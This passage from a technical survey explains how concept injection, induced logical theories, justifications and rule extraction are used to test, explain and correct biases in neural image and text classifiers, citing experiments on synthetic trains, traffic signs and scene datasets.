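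Injection can also help explain mistakes. In some pictures, the network rejected a Type A train and a mapping network failed to detect the train's reinforced car. Injecting "has a reinforced car" corrected the output in 96.1% of these cases. In the same test with passenger cars, injection corrected 98.7%. These results suggest that the missed concepts caused the errors.

#### Real images

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained a network to distinguish four groups of German traffic signs, such as "road closed" and "end of all restrictions". The expected outputs were again known, this time from the road-sign convention. For instance, adding a black band to a "road closed" sign should turn it into "end of all restrictions".

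| Measure | Black symbol | Black band |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons changed | 148 | 43 |
| Outputs as expected: adding, no change expected | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| Outputs as expected: adding, change expected | 91.4% | 98.3% |
| Outputs as expected: removing, no change expected | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Outputs as expected: removing, change expected | 96.0% | 94.7% |

The black symbol needed many more neurons, perhaps because the signs carry many different symbols.

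They also tested MobileNetV2, a ready-made network for classifying ImageNet's everyday photographs, on one class, the Rhodesian ridgeback, a dog breed. The network recognised 70% of the ridgebacks in the validation pictures. Covering the dogs' faces reduced this to 36%, and injecting "Rhodesian ridgeback face" into 109 neurons then raised it to 64%. The injection also corrected 48% of 329 ridgeback pictures that the network had misclassified.

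This is weaker evidence than the results for trains and signs. All the faces used to find the 109 neurons belonged to ridgebacks, so the neurons may represent the breed as a whole rather than its face. Injecting them into pictures of other dogs would be a useful control. If the network then classified many of those dogs as ridgebacks too, the injection would mostly be supplying the classification itself rather than information about the face.

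### Running the test on an induced theory

The same procedure could test an induced theory, with the theory instead of the ontology supplying the expected outputs. For each picture, one would read the concept values with the mapping networks, change one value and apply the theory to the altered set of values. One would then inject the same change into the main network and compare its output with the theory's. A theory that matches the network both before and after such changes would be much better supported than one with high fidelity alone.

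The traffic signal example shows how much injection could add. In the table, "both" stands for a network that needs a top signal and a bottom signal, and "either" for one that accepts any signal. All four theories have perfect fidelity for a network that makes no mistakes on the original dataset, but each predicts a different pattern of outputs after injection.

| Picture | Injected change | Top pair | Bottom pair | Either | Both |
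|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All signals off | top left on | On | not On | On | not On |
| All signals off | bottom left on | not On | On | On | not On |
| Top left and bottom left on | top left off | not On | On | On | not On |
| Top left and bottom left on | bottom left off | On | not On | On | not On |

The method could also be used to test the odd condition in the theory for Type B, "passenger trains that are not empty". If the network uses this condition, injecting "empty train" into pictures of passenger trains that aren't long freight trains should make the network reject them as Type B. If the condition only compensates for a badly read concept, injecting it should make little difference.

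Using the theory's own predictions to choose how many neurons to alter will favour that theory. A researcher could instead fix the number beforehand, or tune it separately for each rival theory and compare them all on new pictures. The researcher would also need to score the cases where the theory predicts a change separately from those where it doesn't, because an injection with no effect would match the prediction in every case where the theory predicts no change.

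Another difficulty is that concepts depend on one another. Adding a passenger car to an empty train makes it no longer empty, but an induced theory has no statement connecting the two. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2025) examines when logic programs give reliable predictions about interventions. They do so if no concept depends on its own negation and no separate constraints rule out combinations of concepts. A simple list of rules for Type A meets both conditions, but adding the constraint "no train is both empty and a passenger train" would break the second. The easiest solution is to test only changes that result in a possible train.

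Nobody appears to have published such a test of an induced theory. The closest work is on *causal abstraction*, which asks whether a simple model describes the steps inside a network as well as its outputs. Its standard test is a swap. The researcher runs two inputs, copies the activations that supposedly represent a concept from the second run into the first, and checks whether the output changes as the simple model predicts. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the resulting measure, interchange intervention accuracy:

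accuracy = (swaps after which the network and the simple model agree) ÷ (swaps tested)

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that in this field the researcher supplies the simple model and then tests it. Theory induction could instead generate the model automatically, and the swaps would then test whether it describes what the network uses.

*Combining Causal Models* also allows for networks that don't follow one simple model on every input. It divides the inputs into groups and assigns each group a different model that is accurate enough within that group. Some of the 18 traffic-signal networks with other theories might work this way, using the top pair for some pictures and the bottom pair for others.

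### Objections to changing activations

An injection may put the network in a state that no picture would produce. For example, 18 neurons indicate a reinforced car while the others still carry information about a train without one. The 18 new values may not occur together either, because each is a separately computed median. The network's output in such a state might be poor evidence of how it normally works.

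The results for trains partly address this concern. If the injections merely disrupted the network, they should often have changed outputs that were supposed to stay the same, but those outputs were as expected in at least 98.4% of cases. Setting an equal number of randomly chosen neurons to their medians would provide a further check, like Elazar and colleagues' control with random directions. Swapping also helps, because the copied values did occur together in some picture, though they may still conflict with the rest of the network's state.

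Test results can also depend on how the network is changed. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), on evaluating causal claims about networks, distinguishes setting a neuron to a fixed value, replacing the calculation of a group of neurons, and copying a value from another run. A theory that passes only one kind of test may pass because of the type of change used.

Backup pathways create the opposite problem. If several groups of neurons carry the same concept, changing one group may have no effect because the others are enough to produce the same output. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite saw signs of this in 2023, when they compared their medians with a method that changes activations until a probe gives the desired answer. That method produced the expected output for 65.3% of pictures with "war train", while the medians did so for 99.0%. They suggest that the neurons are so redundant that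 the probe learned to use only a few, and the method left most of the others unchanged.

For the same reason, changing only the four neurons that Input Reduce kept for "war train" might not alter the output. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) explains that a probe limited to a few inputs picks more or less arbitrarily among correlated activations.

Changing more neurons reduces the risk from backups but increases the risk of altering other concepts. In both versions of their work, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite found that performance fell when they selected too few or too many neurons. A failed injection is therefore harder to interpret than a successful one, because it may mean that the network doesn't use the concept, or only that the injection missed some of the neurons that carry it.

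More flexible methods have a further weakness. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) learns which part of the activations to swap so that the output changes as a short program specifies. This avoids building a special dataset of altered examples, and an induced theory could probably serve as the program. But a search for activations on which the theory succeeds may find some even if the network doesn't normally use them that way. Testing on fresh examples helps, and so does running the same search for a theory known to be wrong. If the wrong theory does almost as well, the induced theory's success is only weak evidence that it describes what the network uses.

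With artificial pictures, a researcher can avoid much of this by redrawing the train. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite object that the network may misread the new picture, and then the test doesn't show how the concept affects the output once the network has detected it. The two methods therefore work best together. If drawing a reinforced car and injecting that concept both change the output for the same pictures, neither an unnatural state nor a misread picture is likely to explain the change.

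## Using the theory to explain single decisions and find faults

People who question a network's output are usually asking about one case, such as a single rejected picture. They need only the part of the network's theory called a *justification*, which is a smallest set of definitions and observed concepts that entails the output.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite give a formal definition. Let O′ contain the ontology's statements together with the facts that the mapping networks read from the picture, and let φ be the network's output, such as TypeB(i₁). A subset J of O′ is a justification for φ if

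J ⊨ φ, and J′ ⊭ φ for every J′ ⊂ J

"Smallest" therefore means that J contains nothing superfluous. A picture can have several justifications, some longer than others.

Their example is the freight train from the beginning of this subject, which the Type B network accepted. Given only the ontology and the output, the train could be a passenger train or a long freight train. The mapping networks then add three facts: ¬PassengerTrain(i₁), LongTrain(i₁) and FreightTrain(i₁). The justification has four statements:

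1. LongTrain(i₁)
2. FreightTrain(i₁)
3. LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain
4. TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain

Statements 1–3 entail that i₁ is a long freight train, and statement 4 then implies that it is Type B. The argument fails if any one of the four is removed. The fact ¬PassengerTrain(i₁) is absent because the argument works without it. If the train had also been a passenger train, PassengerTrain(i₁) and statement 4 would have formed a second justification.

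Rejections need negative facts. For instance, ¬PassengerTrain(x) and ¬FreightTrain(x), together with statements 3 and 4, entail ¬TypeB(x).

Leite and colleagues replace the ontology with the induced theory and generate explanations in the same way. For the freight train, the learned definition of Type B replaces statements 3 and 4. An output that contradicts the ontology may be the network's mistake, because the ontology defines what Type B trains are. But the induced theory describes the network, so if an output contradicts it, the mistake may be in the theory.

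### How often the justifications were correct

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tested justifications from the ontology on 1,000 pictures for each main network, all showing trains of the type the network recognises. For each main network, they used the four mapping networks whose inputs Input Reduce had selected. A justification counted as correct if the mapping networks had identified all its concepts correctly.

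| Main network | All justifications correct | Some correct | None correct | No justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Type B | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Type C | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

"Some correct" means that one justification is sound but another relies on a misidentified concept. This happens if the mapping networks recognise a long freight train but also mistake it for a passenger train. If they miss the real reason and detect a false one, no justification is correct.

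A picture has no justification if the mapping networks miss a concept that the argument needs, or if the list omits that concept. Each list here covered both halves of its type's definition, which rules out the second cause. The 3.0% for Type B must therefore come from misread concepts, which fits the lower accuracy of that network's probes.

The 14.3% for Type A is harder to explain, since three of its four mapping networks were more than 99% accurate. The fourth, for "has a freight wagon", was only 92.6% accurate, but freight wagons don't appear in the definition of Type A. An error about them could still produce a second, worthless justification. If a mapping network wrongly detected a freight wagon in an empty train, the two readings would contradict each other and so entail everything, including TypeA(x).

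At least one correct justification existed for 96.3% to 99.8% of the pictures. That is a good result, but the test covered only trains that the networks should accept, so it doesn't measure how well the method explains rejections. A justification also counted as correct if it was true of the picture, which is easier to establish than whether the network used the concept.

### Repairing missing and contradictory observations

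De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite mention established methods for such failures but didn't test them. One is *abduction*, which adds the fewest assumptions that restore an explanation. It looks for a smallest set H such that

theory + observations + H ⊨ output

without creating a contradiction. The user has to specify which facts H may contain, because otherwise the easiest assumption is the output itself.

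Suppose the Type B network accepts a picture, and the mapping networks output 0.97 for "freight train", 0.46 for "long train" and 0.03 for "passenger train". A cautious user might treat outputs between 0.3 and 0.7 as unknown. The observations are then FreightTrain(x) and ¬PassengerTrain(x), which together with the theory don't imply that the train is of Type B. Assuming LongTrain(x) as well is enough to imply it, while assuming PassengerTrain(x) would contradict an observation. The explanation is then "a freight train, and of Type B on the assumption that it is long".

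With the usual threshold of 0.5, the same picture produces a contradiction. The value 0.46 becomes ¬LongTrain(x), and the three observations entail that the train is not of Type B. *Belief revision* withdraws the fewest observations that restore consistency:

| Observation withdrawn | Consistent with Type B? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FreightTrain(x) | no | A train that is neither long nor a passenger train can't be Type B |
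| ¬LongTrain(x) | yes | It could be a long freight train |
| ¬PassengerTrain(x) | yes | It could be a passenger train |

The two possible withdrawals work equally well logically, but withdrawing ¬LongTrain(x) fits the outputs better because its output of 0.46 is almost undecided, unlike the other's 0.03. Abduction can then add LongTrain(x) and complete the explanation.

A third option, *paraconsistent reasoning*, keeps the contradictory observations but uses a logic in which a contradiction doesn't entail every statement. It would block the worthless justification for Type A and still let an inspector see the disagreement.

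An induced theory doesn't connect its concepts to each other, so the user first has to add statements such as "no empty train has a freight wagon".

Repairs can also hide faults. If the network accepted a short freight train because of something in the background, the smallest repair would still be to assume that the train is long. An explanation should therefore list its assumptions separately, so that a person can check them against the picture.

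The same risk arises when a program uses abduced concepts as training labels. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) illustrates this method, called abductive learning, with the driving rule "stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light". The label "stop" fits a pedestrian, a red light or both, and if the program guesses wrong, it trains the concept reader on a wrong label.

### Finding the fault

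When the network misclassifies a picture, a justification can narrow down where the error arose. If the network accepts a short freight train and the justification includes LongTrain(x), a person can see that LongTrain(x) is false. The network has therefore probably misjudged the train's length, and the way it combines length with freight may be fine.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) produced similar explanations for language models in *J-Miner*, extracting rules from classifiers fine-tuned for tasks such as detecting toxic messages and judging sentiment. Their variables are words decoded from the model's internal states, and these words need not occur in the text. For one negative text, "worse" and "amazing" were both active although neither appeared in it. A rule of at most five conditions, or a weighted sum of 16 variables, then reproduces the classification and identifies the variables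 responsible.

The weighted sums agreed with the classifiers on 88.8% of texts, averaged over six two-class tasks. On 281 texts that the classifiers got wrong, the sums made the same mistake 66.2% of the time, compared with 50.9% for rules based on the words in the texts. When Gao and colleagues refitted the weights to the correct labels, the sums still made the same mistake 63.7% of the time. Much of the error therefore seems to be in the internal variables before any rule combines them. A deletion test gave better evidence than agreement alone. When Gao and colleagues deleted parts of texts that the rules picked out, the classifier's score moved in the predicted direction more often than after comparable random deletions.

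The newer version of *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the network's own calculations more directly to explain single images. It ranks the last layer's features by their contribution to the predicted class, then adds them one at a time until that class has the highest score. The final layer is guaranteed to give the same answer with all other features set to zero, but the guarantee does not extend to earlier layers. The median number of features selected was one for ResNet-50 and between three and seven for three other networks. Many features were active without being selected. In one class, a feature was active in 78.1% of images but needed in only 10.0%, so a condition in an explanation may be true of an image without being needed for the prediction.

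Geng and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people find a bias. In their study, 465 participants learned from example images and then predicted a model's output on new ones. One task used a biased classifier of huskies and wolves. VisionLogic helped participants significantly more than two established concept-based methods on this task and on a second one, but not on a third.

A fault that affects a whole class is easier to find in the theory than in single justifications. The standard example is a network that classified a husky as a wolf because of the snow behind it. Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Bias Correction in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used NeSyFOLD to extract a similar rule from a network that distinguishes desert roads from streets. The rule classified an image as a desert road if a certain "sky" filter was on.

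The sky is a sensible clue for telling these two classes apart, since buildings often hide it in streets. The clue would fail on a street photographed under an open sky or a desert road photographed from above. Ordinary test images may include few such cases, so accuracy can stay high even if the rule looks suspicious to a reader.

### Correcting a bias through the rules

Deleting "sky" from an extracted rule doesn't change the network. Padalkar and colleagues' method, NeSyBiCor, uses the rules to decide what to change and then retrains the network:

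1. A person lists undesired and desired concepts for each class. For desert roads, "sky" and "building" were undesired, while "ground", "sand" and "desert" were desired.
2. For each concept, the program finds the filters in the rules that carry its name and count in favour of the class. It averages each filter's output over the ten images that activate it most, then averages these results across the filters. This gives a vector for the concept.
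3. Retraining minimises the usual classification loss plus a second term, summed over all images and filters: 0.05 × (similarity to undesired vectors) − 0.001 × (similarity to desired vectors).
4. Every five passes through the data, the program extracts new rules and updates the vectors. Otherwise, a network that has unlearned clear skies might start using cloudy ones.

This was tested on six sets of scenes, with 4,000 training and 1,000 test images per class. All figures below describe the extracted rules before and after retraining. The last column gives the share of classified training images for which the rules relied on an undesired concept.

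| Classes | Accuracy | Fidelity | Conditions in the rules | Undesired concept used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert road, street | 97% → 97% | 97% → 96% | 10 → 4 | 46% → 0% |
| Bathroom, bedroom | 92% → 93% | 92% → 88% | 23 → 6 | 11% → 0% |
| Desert road, highway | 86% → 86% | 91% → 77% | 27 → 6 | 46% → 36% |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 91% → 93% | 93% → 86% | 23 → 9 | 36% → 1% |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 86% → 78% | 87% → 74% | 41 → 11 | 66% → 47% |
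| Desert road, driveway, highway | 79% → 74% | 82% → 78% | 51 → 24 | 67% → 29% |
| Average | 89% → 87% | 90% → 83% | 29 → 10 | 45% → 19% |

The first row is the clearest success. The sky rule disappeared, accuracy stayed the same, and the new rules agreed with the network on 96% of images. In the other rows, the evidence is weaker because fidelity fell. In the bathroom, bedroom and kitchen set, the new rules disagree with the network on about a quarter of the images, so the network may use undesired concepts in ways the rules don't capture.

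Padalkar and colleagues suggest that a network that is less accurate on these images could be more accurate on images from another source. That improvement is the main reason to remove a bias, but their test images came from the same collection as the training images. The person's list can also be wrong. In the journal version, Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who bans "bed" for bedrooms, which could leave the network without a good way to recognise them.

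Correction is simpler when the rules themselves make the classifications. Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025) learned short programs from labelled images, using concepts supplied by a vision-language model, in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*. On a dataset with deliberate shortcuts, some programs used the colours red and gold, which were irrelevant to the true rules. Balanced accuracy with one model was 66.1%, and removing the two colours from the vocabulary improved performance by 13.3% without retraining the model. *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) used a single correction, "grey is irrelevant", instead of correcting images one by one. This substantially raised test accuracy for the affected class and slightly raised it overall.

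All these corrections depend on someone noticing the bias. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) presents a method for finding candidate biases without bias labels. The method takes a small training step that would correct a network's mistakes and measures how concept activations change. Activations of bias concepts tend to rise when the step corrects a missed case and fall when it corrects a false alarm, whereas those of genuine evidence for the class change much more evenly. Suppressing the identified concepts substantially improved accuracy for the group the network classified least accurately on two standard datasets, one of birds and one of faces. The method produces no rules, but the concepts it finds could be added to the concept list before induction.

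### Uses that survive the authors' caution

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite offer their justifications only as plausible accounts, and compare them to the reasons people construct for a choice after being asked to explain it.

Despite this caution, checking a decision against the picture is still useful. If a justification includes "long train" and the train is short, something has gone wrong, whether or not the network used length. An inspector can also prioritize pictures with missing or contradictory justifications, though someone should first measure whether the network makes more mistakes on them.

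A rule can also still help find biases, provided that it is treated as a lead. A suspicious "sky" condition is a good reason to collect images of streets under open skies and test the network on them, or to inject the concept. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also propose using justifications to find errors and gaps in ontologies. If a network keeps correctly accepting trains that the ontology can't justify, an expert can check whether a definition is missing. That check doesn't depend on how the network works.

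A justification alone isn't enough evidence for other uses. A lender couldn't use one to establish why a network refused an applicant, or to promise that a change in income would reverse the decision. A regulator couldn't conclude that a network ignores a prohibited characteristic just because no justification mentions it.
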